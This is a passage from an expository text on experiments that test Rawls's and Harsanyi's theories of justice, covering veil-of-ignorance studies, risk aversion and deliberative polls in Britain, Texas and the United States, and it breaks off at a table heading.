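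The contrast is large, but it does not favour Rawls over Harsanyi. A student who chose the equal split gave up 40 units on average in the first stage, because the most unequal split paid 120 on average and the equal one paid 80. In return, the student avoided a one-in-two chance of working without the scale. The scale was worth about seven extra sliders, so the expected gain was about

½ × 7.35 × 30 ≈ 110 units.

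The equal split therefore averaged about 70 units more, and a chooser who maximized average income would have taken it. Teng and colleagues interpret Rawls similarly, as recommending the difference principle because it maximizes expected utility over a lifetime. On that interpretation, Rawls and Harsanyi recommend the same choice here, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them describes people better.

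In another version, which is more relevant to the floor constraint, a player needed only 35 units to get the scale, so both players could get it under a split of 160 and 40. A group that wanted everyone to have the means to succeed, and otherwise wanted the highest average, would choose this split. But only 21% of students chose it, compared with 11% in the control, and the difference was not statistically significant.

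Teng and colleagues later removed the sharp threshold. Each student's split now determined how much margin for error the two players had when positioning their sliders, so a smaller share made the work gradually harder. Of these students, 35% chose equality, compared with 21% of those dividing only money. When students divided the money first and the margins for error afterwards, 66% chose equal margins. So the weight students gave to the worst-off depended on both what the worst-off stood to lose and the order of the questions.

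### Making income inherited

Wolf and Lenger asked whether people would still accept unequal market incomes if those incomes depended mostly on the past. Their students in Freiburg voted on four payment schemes, one of which paid everyone the same. They then competed at multiplication problems or crosswords, and each student's rank determined their income under the chosen scheme. In the second round, they voted and competed again, but 80% of each student's income came from the first round.

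All three groups chose equal pay in the first round and the most unequal scheme in the second. This looks like a sudden change of heart until one works out the stakes. If Y₁ and Y₂ are the incomes that the two competitions produced, a student's total was

Y₁ + (0.8Y₁ + 0.2Y₂) = 1.8Y₁ + 0.2Y₂.

The first round therefore carried 90% of the weight. By the second vote, the students already had nearly equal incomes, and only the last tenth was open to competition. One law student described the second round as little more than a run for fun. Together, the two votes resemble a very high income floor with some reward for performance on top.

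Wolf and Lenger regard this as a realization of the difference principle, but the design can't support a claim that specific. Equal pay did not lower the average income, so the students could protect the worst-off without giving anything up. Anyone who disliked risk even slightly would have done the same. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's booklets, by contrast, a higher floor usually meant a lower average, and most groups were unwilling to raise the floor as high as possible.

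The first three groups also had no comparison in which the past mattered less. Sessions published in 2021 added one by giving the two rounds equal weight. Most groups then chose complete equality in both rounds, while groups with mostly inherited income again moved from equality to the most competitive scheme. Inherited income therefore does not explain why the students first chose equality. They seem to have accepted competition once they were secure and had little left to lose.

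### Judging other people's incomes

All these participants had money at stake. Michelbach, Scott and colleagues (2003), in *Doing Rawls Justice*, sought impartial judgments by giving people no stake. They asked 667 undergraduates at two universities in Houston to advise an imaginary society as outside observers. Each student rated nine income distributions from 0 to 10. The average income ranged from $32,000 to $55,000, and the richest fifth earned between two and nine times as much as the poorest fifth.

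The researchers then compared each student's ratings with several patterns, such as always preferring equality or always preferring the higher average. They could classify 76% of the students. Of those, 18% (about 14% of the whole sample) fitted a maximin pattern, in which a student accepts more inequality only if it raises the lowest income. This is a small minority, but a far larger share than the one group in 81 that chose to maximize the lowest income.

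These percentages are not directly comparable. A group's choice does not show the minority who preferred another rule, and even among Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students, 10% initially ranked the difference principle first. The percentages also depend on how students were classified. A student who rated two distributions equally could fit more than one pattern, and Michelbach and colleagues put each student into the first pattern that fitted. They checked for maximin last, so they may have missed some students who also fitted it.

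The study's categories did not include a floor constraint, so it can't show how many students would have preferred one. The closest evidence comes from varying the poverty line. The study told some students that the line was $10,000, which left everyone above it, and told others that it was $15,000, which put the poorest fifth below it in the most unequal distributions. Women rated those distributions lower when the line was $15,000, while men showed no clear difference. But many students already disliked these distributions so much that their ratings had little room to fall. Even with the $10,000 line, 42% gave the richest of these distributions a 0 or a 1.

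Beliefs about why people were rich or poor had a clearer effect. The experimenters told students that effort and ability explained 10%, 50% or 90% of income differences in the imaginary society. White students accepted more inequality when effort and ability explained more of it. Among white men, moving from 10% to 90% shifted overall preference by about six points on a scale from −30 to 30. Minority students did not respond this way. Rawls thinks that talent, and even willingness to work hard, depend largely on luck and do not by themselves justify a higher income. Many of these students evidently disagreed, although they had nothing to gain from any answer.

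### Which part of the finding is stable?

Support for a guaranteed minimum is the most stable part of the original finding. It appeared in groups with different voting rules and gender compositions, and the Freiburg students insisted on a high minimum before they allowed any competition. This is evidence against a market with no redistribution, but it is compatible with a wide range of theories. Both a utilitarian who thinks money matters more to the poor and a follower of Rawls can support a minimum.

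Whether groups reject pure rules depends more on the alternatives. Groups usually avoided the extremes when each had an obvious drawback and a compromise was available. The Freiburg groups chose complete equality when it did not reduce the average, and Bruner's participants put utilitarianism first. The floor constraint may therefore be popular partly because Frohlich and Oppenheimer offered two demanding rules and a moderate one that kept much of the appeal of both.

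The level of the floor and the weight given to the worst-off varied most. The floor varied with participants' politics and perhaps with the number of women, while Teng and colleagues raised the share choosing the best outcome for the worst-off from 14% to 54% by making a low position worse. Some of this variation is reasonable, because people should protect the worst-off more when a low position means a greater loss. Politics and question order also changed the answers, which is harder to justify because neither affected what anyone stood to lose.

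## Do choices behind a veil express fairness or caution about risk?

A person who must choose a rule before learning their income class faces a lottery. Even if they care about nobody else, they may vote for an income floor because they might need it. Someone who thinks poverty is unjust may vote the same way. Most of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose a floor constraint, but we can't infer which motive they had from the vote alone.

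If students mostly wanted insurance, their votes measure how much risk they are willing to bear, which is one of the facts Rawls hides from the people behind his veil. This is less of a problem for Harsanyi, because in his model an equal chance of being anyone makes even a selfish choice impartial.

### How much caution does a floor require?

Economists often describe caution with the utility function

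u(x) = x^(1−g)/(1−g),

where x is income and g measures risk aversion. When g = 1 the formula breaks down and ln x takes its place. An extra dollar is then worth 1/x^g. If g = 0, a dollar is worth the same at every income, and the chooser just wants the highest average. If g = 2, a dollar is worth four times as much at $10,000 as at $20,000. A chooser with g = 2 would accept about $13,300 for certain in place of an even chance of $10,000 or $20,000.

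Suppose a purely selfish chooser applies this to the sample patterns in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's booklet, with an equal chance of landing in each of the five income classes. The table shows, to the nearest $100, the certain income the chooser would value as much as a draw from each pattern.

| g | Pattern 1 (highest average) | Pattern 3 ($14,000 floor) | Pattern 4 (highest floor) |
|---|---|---|---|
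| 0 | $21,600 | $21,200 | $18,200 |
| 1 | $20,000 | $20,400 | $18,000 |
| 2 | $18,500 | $19,600 | $17,900 |
| 7 | $14,400 | $17,000 | $17,200 |

The chooser picks pattern 1 when g is below about 0.6, pattern 3 when g is between about 0.6 and about 6, and pattern 4 only when g is higher. No risk-averse chooser prefers pattern 2 to pattern 3. These figures assume equal class shares. With the booklet's shares, the chooser picks pattern 3 when g is between about 1.4 and about 8.

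Economists who model saving and insurance often use values of g between about 1 and 4. A selfish person with ordinary caution would often pick the same distribution as someone applying a $14,000 floor. A selfish person would pick the difference principle's distribution only if they were unusually cautious. At g = 6, for example, they would accept a certain $11,400 in place of an even chance of $10,000 or $20,000.

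Howe and Roemer (1981) reached a related result in *Rawlsian Justice as the Core of a Game* by treating the choice of a distribution as a game in which any group may reject a proposal and withdraw. The game's core is the set of proposals that no group has reason to reject. Howe and Roemer derived the difference principle as the core by assuming extreme risk aversion, and milder aversion leads to other distributions.

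The small stakes weaken the insurance explanation. The students stood to win or lose a few dollars, or at most about $40, and a sensible person has little reason to insure against losing so little. If they were being cautious, they were probably imagining the dollar figures as annual incomes, as the booklet asked them to. Their caution would then be partly hypothetical, just as their fairness might be.

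### Average income is not average utility

The same calculation also changes what the group results imply about Harsanyi's rule. Frohlich and Oppenheimer counted a group as agreeing with Harsanyi only if it maximized average income, which few groups did, but Harsanyi's chooser maximizes average utility. If g describes how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, the average utility of the five income classes is the same quantity the selfish chooser was calculating. Harsanyi's rule therefore selects pattern 3 for any g between about 0.6 and 6, which is the same pattern selected by a group that sets a floor of $14,000.

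The popularity of the floor constraint may thus fit Harsanyi better than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's count suggests. But it doesn't prove that the students were utilitarians, because the two rules sometimes lead to different choices. Suppose a society can have incomes of $21,000, $20,000, $19,000, $16,000 and $14,000, or incomes of $50,000, $40,000, $30,000, $20,000 and $13,900. A $14,000 floor rules out the second pattern because its lowest income is $100 too low. A utilitarian would still choose the second pattern at any of the values of g discussed here, because everyone else gains so much.

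An experimenter could test this directly by offering pairs of this kind. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups voted on rules for patterns they had not seen, so they may have meant the floor as a rule of thumb for avoiding bad outcomes, without thinking about incomes just below it.

### Removing the other person

An experiment can separate insurance from fairness by keeping the lottery and removing the people who would benefit from the chooser's fairness. Schildberg-Hörisch (2010), in *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?*, did this with pairs of players, and the working paper, Hörisch (2008), gives the detailed results. The participants were 167 students at the University of Mannheim.

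Each student decided how to divide 12 units, worth a euro each, between two roles. The first role started with all 12, and the second received half a unit for every unit the first gave up. An equal split therefore required the first role to give up eight units, which left both roles with four and reduced the total from 12 to eight.

The experiment had three versions. In one, students knew that they had the first role and another student had the second. In another, they chose the division behind a veil, before a random draw gave them one role and another student the other. In the third, they faced the same draw, but nobody filled the other role and the experimenters kept its money. A student who gave up units in this version could only be insuring against a bad draw.

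| Version | Students | Mean units given up | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known role | 36 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 2.37 |
| Risk only | 167 | 3.07 | 2.72 | 3.69 |
| Veil | 131 | 3.48 | 2.81 | 5.00 |

Students gave up about twice as much behind the veil as when they knew their role. But they gave up nearly 90% of the veil amount when nobody else could benefit. Adding a second person made almost no difference to how much men gave up, while women gave up 1.3 more units on average. The increase among women was statistically significant, though only 40 women took part in the veil version.

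Individual students varied a good deal around the averages. All 131 students in the veil version also played the risk-only version, so Hörisch could compare each student's two choices. About 44% made the same choice in both, 35% gave up more when another person was present, and 21% gave up less. Those who gave up less may have cared about the other person too. Every unit given up wasted half a unit, so a student who wanted the pair to earn as much as possible had a reason to give up less.

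Full equality, which maximin recommends here, attracted 13.7% of students behind the veil and 4.2% in the risk-only version. Because students could give up only whole units, a selfish student would have needed a g (risk aversion) of only about 4 to choose it, not the infinite risk aversion economists have often claimed. But extreme caution doesn't explain most of these choices, since 14 students chose equality behind the veil but not in the risk-only version, and only three chose it in both. Most of the few students who followed the difference principle seem to have cared about how the other person fared.

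*Friedman, Harsanyi, Rawls, Boulding – or Somebody Else?* (Traub and colleagues, 2005) compared how participants judged income distributions when they would receive one of the incomes themselves and when they were outside umpires judging incomes for other people. When participants knew the probabilities, they were on average more averse to inequality as umpires, which suggests that they cared about more than insurance. When they did not know the probabilities, they were less averse to inequality as umpires, so some of their support for equality probably came from worry about their own position. According to Teng and colleagues, only 9% of the participants followed the difference principle.

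Support for maximin varied widely across other experiments. In two that Hörisch cites, people chose among societies for themselves or their imaginary grandchildren, and about 20% made choices compatible with maximin. In an older experiment, participants divided $3 between the high and low scorers in a test of motor skill. When they knew their score, 13% chose a division compatible with maximin, compared with 52% when they didn't. In another experiment, with no money at stake, between 65% and 83% chose the difference principle. Most of these designs can't show whether a choice came from caution or from a preference for equality.

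### Predicting the veiled choice from two simpler ones

If caution and concern for others are the only motives, measuring each one separately should let us predict what a person will choose behind the veil. Kariv and Zame (2009), in *Behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proved that this is possible under certain assumptions and then tested it on students at UCLA and Yale Law School.

Their method turns every outcome for two people into an equivalent outcome for one. For example, suppose Anna thinks that four units for herself and four for Ben are as good as five for herself and none for Ben. She also thinks that 12 for Ben and none for herself are as good as one for herself and none for Ben. Behind a veil, she has to choose between a certain four units each and a coin toss that gives one of them 12 and the other nothing. For her, this is the same as choosing between a certain five units for herself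 and an even chance of 12 or one, so her choice depends on her attitude to risk.

The method implies that selfish people, who give nothing away when they know their role, should choose the same way behind the veil as they do in a private gamble. People who are already impartial, and treat the other player's money exactly like their own, should choose the same way behind the veil as when they know their role, so we would learn nothing new about them from the veil.

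In Kariv and Zame's experiment, students divided tokens between two accounts at varying prices. Depending on the version, the accounts represented the student and another person, two outcomes of a private gamble, or two positions behind a veil. Many selfish students made similar choices in the gamble and behind the veil, but a substantial number did not. Most students chose quite consistently within each version, but their preferences varied greatly, from utilitarian to Rawlsian.

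The exceptions suggest that for some people the veil does more than add risk, although it's hard to be sure what else it does. The theory assumes that if each possible result of one lottery is at least as good as the corresponding result of another, the first lottery is at least as good overall. Someone who doesn't mind which of two people gets a prize, but thinks a coin toss should decide, violates this assumption because they value the fairness of the procedure, which the theory doesn't account for. The exceptions might also be people who chose inconsistently, and one of Kariv and Zame's tests was too weak to distinguish the behaviour of selfish students from that of the others.

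### When the veil favours the greater number

Two more recent research programmes seem to disagree about how the veil affects people's choices. *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports that it made people more utilitarian, while in experiments by researchers at DeepMind it made them more likely to help the worst-off.

Huang, Greene and Bazerman used moral dilemmas in place of income distributions. In the best known, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a sixth off a footbridge into its path. Participants in the veil group first imagined that they had an equal chance of being any of the six, and said what they would want the decision-maker to do if they considered only their own interests. Pushing would give them a five in six chance of living, and not pushing a one in six chance. They then read the ordinary version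 of the dilemma and judged whether pushing was morally acceptable. They were more likely to approve of pushing than a control group that read only the ordinary version.

The researchers found the same effect in several other cases. One, described by The Ladders, was a medical dilemma in which taking one patient off oxygen would save nine others. In another, participants chose whether a real $200 donation would go to a charity in the United States or a more effective one in India. According to Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020), participants behind the veil imagined a one in three chance of being an American who would benefit and a two in three chance of being an Indian who would. They were more likely to give the money to the Indian charity.

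The exercise may have just made people think about numbers. A later paper, *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning mitigates self-serving bias* (Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, 2021), addressed this worry with a control group. In an experiment, 735 people considered a self-driving car that could hit nine pedestrians or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger. The veil group imagined having a one in ten chance of being the passenger. The control group imagined a nine in ten chance, so they did similar arithmetic without being impartial. Afterwards, the veil group gave more utilitarian answers than the control group.

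Even with this control, some of the difference could come from the control group moving away from the utilitarian answer. A person who imagines probably being the passenger has a selfish reason to oppose swerving, and may then stick to that answer when asked the moral question. Huang, Greene and Bazerman report that anchoring, in which an earlier answer influences a later one, does not explain their overall results.

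Bruno et al. (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, compared a veil modelled on Rawls with one modelled on Harsanyi in dilemmas about self-driving cars. The veil affected people's judgments, but the effect seemed to depend on the order in which they received information. People were also less utilitarian when personally involved.

### When the veil favours the worst-off

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, studied how people choose a principle for an AI assistant. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and analysed the answers of the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four players who harvested trees for money. The players had fields of different densities, so some could expect a much larger harvest than others.

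The participant chose one of two principles for an AI assistant that would help with the harvest. The assistant could "collect as many trees as possible", which in practice meant helping in the dense fields, or it could collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start. Half the participants chose before they knew which field they would get, and half chose after. The other three players were computer programs, but in every study except the fourth, the researchers told participants that these players were people.

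The table shows how much the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged. For example, if half of the people who knew their position chose to help, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% of those behind the veil did.

| Study | People analysed | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic version | 209 | 9.3 |
| 2. Larger repeat | 776 | 2.6 |
| 3. Real-time game | 707 | 2.2 |
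| 4. Participants knew the others were programs | 213 | 4.5 |
| 5. Principles labelled "A" and "B" | 196 | No significant effect |

In DeepMind's summary, *How can we build human values into AI?*, Gabriel and McKee (2023) include a chart showing that almost three-quarters of participants behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, compared with a far lower share of those who knew their position. They describe the pattern as consistent across all five versions, overlooking the weak result in the fifth.

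Comparing people behind the veil with people who know their position cannot separate fairness from caution. Hiding people's positions keeps them from favoring their own, but it also gives them a selfish reason to protect the worst-off, since they might be among them. Weidinger and colleagues therefore asked participants about their attitude to risk and had raters check whether their explanations mentioned fairness. In the first study, risk attitudes accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and mentions of fairness accounted for 51%. Political orientation accounted for no more than 2.5%.

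These figures probably overstate the importance of fairness. People gave their explanations after choosing, and someone who has just chosen to help "the most disadvantaged" will naturally call that fair, whatever their reason was. A general questionnaire about risk is also an imperfect measure of caution in this game, which makes caution look less important than it is.

The last two studies provide some independent evidence for each explanation. In the fourth, participants had nobody else to be fair to, as in Schildberg-Hörisch's risk-only version, but the veil still had an effect, which looks like insurance. Participants still often mentioned fairness, though less often than people who believed they were playing with humans. In the fifth, participants saw charts of the same payoffs without the verbal descriptions. Someone who only wanted insurance could have read everything they needed from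 the charts, so the weaker effect suggests that words about disadvantage contributed to the veil's effect. But with only 196 people, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice when it no longer benefited them. After the game, each participant received a new random position and said which principle they would choose for a hypothetical further round. The researchers looked at participants whose first choice had helped them but would not help them in the new position. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil would do so again, compared with 30% of those who had made that choice knowing their position.

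This fits the idea that the veil leads people to principles they really accept. But it may also reflect who was in each group. Many of those who had known they were in a poor field probably chose to help the disadvantaged because it benefited them, so they had little reason to repeat that choice when they moved to a rich one. The veil also didn't make every choice last. Among people who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, 29% of the veil group would do so again from a poor position, compared with 33% of the others. In the fourth and fifth studies, the veil made no significant difference to whether people repeated their choice.

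### Why the two results are compatible

The tasks gave people different alternatives. In the footbridge case, people choose between saving more lives and following a moral rule against killing someone. They can't choose a better outcome for the worst-off person, because someone dies either way. In the tree task, people choose between a larger total and helping those who have least, and neither choice breaks any rule.

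The outcomes also differ. In the footbridge dilemma a person either lives or dies, so everyone who wants to live prefers a five in six chance of survival to a one in six chance, however cautious they are. Caution matters only when outcomes vary in amount. Suppose the assistant can add ten trees to a field that yields ten, or 16 to a field that yields 40. A chooser with g = 1 would rather double the smaller yield than increase the larger one by 40%, even though doubling adds fewer trees. The same person would want the decision-maker to push on the footbridge. The same moderate, entirely selfish caution can therefore produce both results.

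The 2021 ventilator experiments also show that maximizing the total good and helping the worst-off can require the same choice. A doctor has one ventilator and two patients, aged 65 and 25, and whoever gets it will live to 80. The older patient arrived first. The veil increased support for saving the younger patient, especially among older participants, who opposed it without the veil. Saving the younger patient is the utilitarian choice, since it saves 55 years of life instead of 15. But anyone who applied maximin to whole lives would also choose it, because the shorter of the two lives would then last 65 years instead of 25.

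Greene, Huang and Bazerman, in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, argue that their findings support consequentialism, the view that what matters morally is the outcome. The evidence for that is thin. The veil exercise asks people to consider only their chance of survival, so it leaves out any objection to how the survivors were saved. It may show that people become more utilitarian when they ignore that objection, but a critic would reply that they ought not to ignore it. The findings are also weak evidence against giving priority to the worst-off. *What guides moral decision-making*, in PNAS Nexus, describes an experiment that did make people choose between protecting the worst-off person and reducing total harm. The 52 volunteers, at a South Korean university, had to allocate harm, and they tended to put the worst-off person first.

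### Caution on other people's behalf

This section has so far treated caution as a selfish motive that competes with fairness. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be part of fairness, because someone who chooses a principle for a whole society imposes risks on other people. Weithman (2025), in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, explains and criticizes her argument.

Buchak starts from a theory of how an individual may reasonably treat risk. The chooser takes the worst outcome as guaranteed and then adds the possible improvements, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that much. If the weight equals the probability, the result is the ordinary average. A cautious person uses smaller weights, such as the square of the probability. For the five equally likely incomes in pattern 3, this gives

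14,000 + (0.8² × 2,000) + (0.6² × 5,000) + (0.4² × 3,000) + (0.2² × 7,000) = 17,840.

The corresponding figures are 17,280 for pattern 1, 17,200 for pattern 2 and 16,920 for pattern 4. This chooser therefore also selects the distribution with the $14,000 floor, even though an extra dollar has the same value to them at every income. Their caution comes entirely from the weights, which count the lowest income class nine times as heavily as the highest.

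Buchak's moral claim is that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Behind the veil, each party should therefore choose cautiously for everyone. This view lies between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. Worse-off people count for more, but everyone counts for something, so a small gain for the poorest does not always outweigh a large gain for others.

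Weithman attacks the assumption that the parties have an equal chance of being each person. To use it, they would have to know how many people would be in each social class under every principle they are considering, and Weithman doubts that anyone could know this for some of the principles. Buchak replies that if the information were available, knowing it would not make the parties less impartial. Weithman answers that impartiality is not enough, because principles for a society's basic institutions have to express more demanding moral ideals, which rule out letting the parties rely on this information. Weithman allows that Buchak's principle may suit other questions of distribution.

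Experimenters can avoid the practical part of this objection by fixing the odds with a random draw. Even then, a vote for an income floor could reflect caution for oneself or caution on behalf of others. Schildberg-Hörisch's method could help separate these motives if experimenters added a version in which the draw determined only other people's incomes. Participants who still paid for a floor in that version would be insuring other people.

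## How does a deliberative poll estimate informed opinion?

Deliberative polls give people information, unlike the veil-of-ignorance experiments, which withheld it. James Fishkin aims to estimate what people would think about an issue if they had a better chance to learn about and discuss it.

In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) contrast deliberative polling with thought experiments about a veil of ignorance, in which the philosopher has to stipulate how people would reason. They define deliberation as weighing competing considerations through discussion. The discussion should be well informed, civil and balanced, and should cover every view that a sizeable part of the population holds. Participants should judge arguments on their merits. These requirements apply to the procedure, so a participant who listens to every argument about a tax and then opposes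 it because it would cost him money has still deliberated, although he would fail Rawls's test of impartiality.

### Why informed opinion might differ from ordinary opinion

George Gallup, who pioneered modern opinion polling in the 1930s, hoped that polls and mass media would recreate the New England town meeting on a national scale. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) argue in *Considered Opinions* that this failed mainly because few respondents have thought much about the questions. They cite the political scientist Philip Converse, who compared people's answers to the same question two years apart. The answers looked roughly as if a small group had a settled view and everyone else replied at random.

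Fishkin's explanation is rational ignorance. Voters have little reason to become informed, because one opinion among millions will almost certainly change nothing. In a deliberative poll, a voter is one of a few hundred participants and belongs to a discussion group of about a dozen. Other people will hear what they say, and officials or television viewers may pay attention to the result. The event therefore gives people both information and a reason to use it.

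Two rival views imply that all this effort is unnecessary. One is that people use shortcuts that lead them to roughly the opinions they would hold if well informed. For example, someone who doesn't understand a pensions bill might follow a trade union they trust. The other is that individuals make mistakes, but the mistakes cancel out across the population. If either view is right, average opinion should barely move during a deliberative poll, though on the second view many individuals might change their minds in opposite directions.

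### What each step is for

Organizers begin with a random sample, because volunteers for a political discussion are likely to be unusual. They interview everyone in the sample before inviting them to the event. The first answers therefore come from people who haven't started preparing, and researchers can later check whether those who accepted differed from those who declined. Organizers also pay expenses, and often a fee, to attract people who would not normally give up a weekend for politics.

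Participants then receive briefing materials with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory group whose members disagree on the issue checks the materials for accuracy and balance. Without this check, the organizers could change participants' opinions by leaving out one side's best argument.

At the event, the organizers assign people to small groups at random, because most people otherwise discuss politics with friends who agree with them. Trained moderators encourage quiet members, restrain talkative ones and make sure that the group covers the arguments in the briefing. The groups also agree on questions for panels of experts or politicians with opposing views, so participants can raise doubts that the briefing did not settle and hear more than one answer.

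Finally, the participants answer the original questions again, confidentially. They never vote as a group or try to reach a consensus, so they have less reason to compromise than Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did. But what others in their group seem to think may still influence them.

### The estimate

Opinion may also change during these weeks for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a scandal or a rise in fuel prices. Organizers therefore often survey a control group that does not deliberate. Let D₁ and D₂ be the deliberators' average support for a policy before and after the event, and let C₁ and C₂ be the control group's averages at about the same times. The estimated effect of the event is

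(D₂ − D₁) − (C₂ − C₁).

Suppose support for a carbon tax rises from 40% to 58% among deliberators. Support among controls rises from 42% to 47% over the same weeks, which include a heatwave. The estimated effect of deliberation is 18 − 5 = 13 points. Adding this to the controls' latest figure gives an estimate of 60% for what public support would now be if everyone had taken part. The deliberators' final figure is lower than this because they started two points below the controls.

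The formula assumes that if the deliberators had stayed at home, they would have changed as much as the controls did. This may be wrong, because people who agree to spend a weekend discussing a policy may already be more open to changing their minds about it. Luskin and colleagues call the method a quasi-experiment because chance does not decide who deliberates. They think the problem is small when the control group is a separate random sample and the people who attend resemble those who don't. An organizer could reduce the problem by inviting more people than the event can hold and choosing at random among those who accept.

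In some polls, researchers survey the control group only once, at about the time of the event. They then have to compare D₂ with C₂ directly, which works only if the two groups would have given similar answers at the start.

### Crime in Britain, 1994

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Interviewers questioned 869 people, 74% of those they tried to reach, and 301 of them attended. Participants received £50 and a weekend at a good hotel. They spent five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and members of parliament.

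Participants closely resembled nonparticipants. Luskin and colleagues compared the two groups on 102 items and found significant differences on 14, most of them small. The clearest difference was in knowledge. Before the event, participants were 7 to 11 points more likely to know the answer to five of the eight factual questions.

Opinion changed significantly on 35 of 52 questions about policy and the causes of crime. Chance alone would produce two or three such changes. The table shows average answers to some of these questions on a five-point scale, where 5 means the strongest agreement.

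| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
| Send fewer people to prison | 2.79 | 3.14 |
| Give every murderer a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Protect the right to silence under police questioning | 2.81 | 3.19 |
| Make court rules less favourable to the accused | 3.25 | 3.47 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

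Participants became less keen on prison and more protective of suspects' rights, although they also agreed more with the general claim that court rules favour the accused too much. They put more faith in parents and schools as ways to prevent crime, and less in reducing unemployment and poverty. These shifts are moderate, at most about half a point on the questions in the table. Average opinion on the death penalty and the harshness of prison life did not move, and most participants still favoured both.

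An average can stay stable even when many people change their answers. On the death penalty, 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time, and 8% switched sides. Arguments on the two sides may have persuaded roughly equal numbers of people, as the theory of cancelling errors would suggest. Or some people may have answered inconsistently, as Converse's respondents did. A control group that answered twice would show how often people change their answers without deliberating, but the 1994 figures only compare participants with their own earlier answers.

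Participants also learned a good deal about the subject. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%, and the share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. But 42% still did not know the second fact after a weekend on crime, and participants' general knowledge of politics did not improve. "Better-informed opinion" therefore describes the result more accurately than "informed opinion".

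### How often does opinion move?

The 1994 result was fairly typical. Summarizing the polls up to 2005, Fishkin and Luskin report significant average changes on well over half of all policy questions. Voting intentions often changed more. Before the British general election of 1997, the Conservatives and Labour each lost about 10 points among the deliberators, and the Liberal Democrats gained about 20. In Australia in 1999, support for becoming a republic rose by 16 points.

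Denmark's deliberative poll in 2000, held before a referendum on adopting the euro, was an exception because it produced no appreciable change in voting intentions. Fishkin and Luskin suggest that the Danes were already well informed after six earlier referendums on European questions. Their explanation fits the theory that deliberation matters most for people who know little about the issue, but Fishkin and Luskin offered it after seeing the result. A better test would measure knowledge in advance and use it to predict which polls will produce little change.

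Opinions on a single subject don't always move in the same political direction either. In a 2007 Bulgarian poll on policy towards the Roma minority, the share of participants who agreed that Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%, according to Stanford University. The share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods breed crime and disease that affect everyone rose from 60% to 69%. Participants apparently came to see the problem as more serious but became less willing to deal with it by segregation.

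Deliberation can also affect whether the public has a clear collective preference. Suppose a third of people rank three energy plans A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no plan beats both of the others. This cannot happen if the plans can be placed along a line, such as from cheapest to greenest, so that everyone likes a plan less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Fishkin and Luskin report that deliberation raises the share of people whose rankings fit such a line, at least on issues that had not attracted much attention before. Participants may still disagree about the best plan, but majority voting is less likely to produce such a cycle.

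### Electricity in Texas, 1996 to 1998

In the 1990s, the Public Utility Commission of Texas required electricity companies to consult their customers when planning future supply. According to UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998), the commission wanted companies to survey scientific samples of people who had first had a chance to become informed. *What Texans want from their electric utility* reports that the eight largest investor-owned companies all used deliberative polls, with very consistent trends across companies. Each poll had about 200 participants.

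In the best-known result, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%, averaged over the eight polls, according to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Energy Choices* (2010). The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) gives the extra payment as $2 to $5 a month. In the 1998 Houston poll, the share who wanted the local company to use more renewable energy rose from 51% before the weekend to 76% afterwards, and support for more energy-efficiency programmes rose from 48% to 64%.

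Luskin, Fishkin and Plane (1999) analysed eight regional polls on electricity together, which gives stronger evidence than a single weekend would. Sampling error can't explain a rise of 32 points. A single percentage from a sample of 200 has a margin of error of about seven points, and averaging the eight polls reduces it further. The rise is the change in answers from before to after, without subtracting any change in a control group, so other events could in principle have contributed. But the companies held their polls at different times over about two years, and a passing news story could hardly have produced similar shifts in all of them.

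The figure is also easy to overstate because it counts people who said they would pay a few dollars more, without having to do so. It does not show how many would have signed up for a more expensive tariff, or whether they would have paid $20. It is better evidence of what customers wanted their company to plan for, which was the question the commission had to answer.

Companies and regulators acted on the results. *Listening to Customers* (Lehr, Guild and colleagues, 2003) credits the polls with helping to build 1,000 megawatts of new renewable projects in Texas. Cheaper technology and landowners who saw that they could make money from wind also contributed, according to the National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas*.

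### America in One Room, 2019

Opinions about a local electricity supply are probably easier to change than opinions that divide political parties. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for a long weekend called America in One Room. In groups of about 13, they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour), and a control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions without deliberating.

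*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) focuses on 26 proposals that sharply divided the parties. On each proposal, at least 15% of Democrats were at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans were at the other. In each party, a majority of those with an opinion were also on the same side of the scale as the members at its end. The table shows average ratings for eight of the 26.

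| Proposal | Republicans, before and after | Democrats, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
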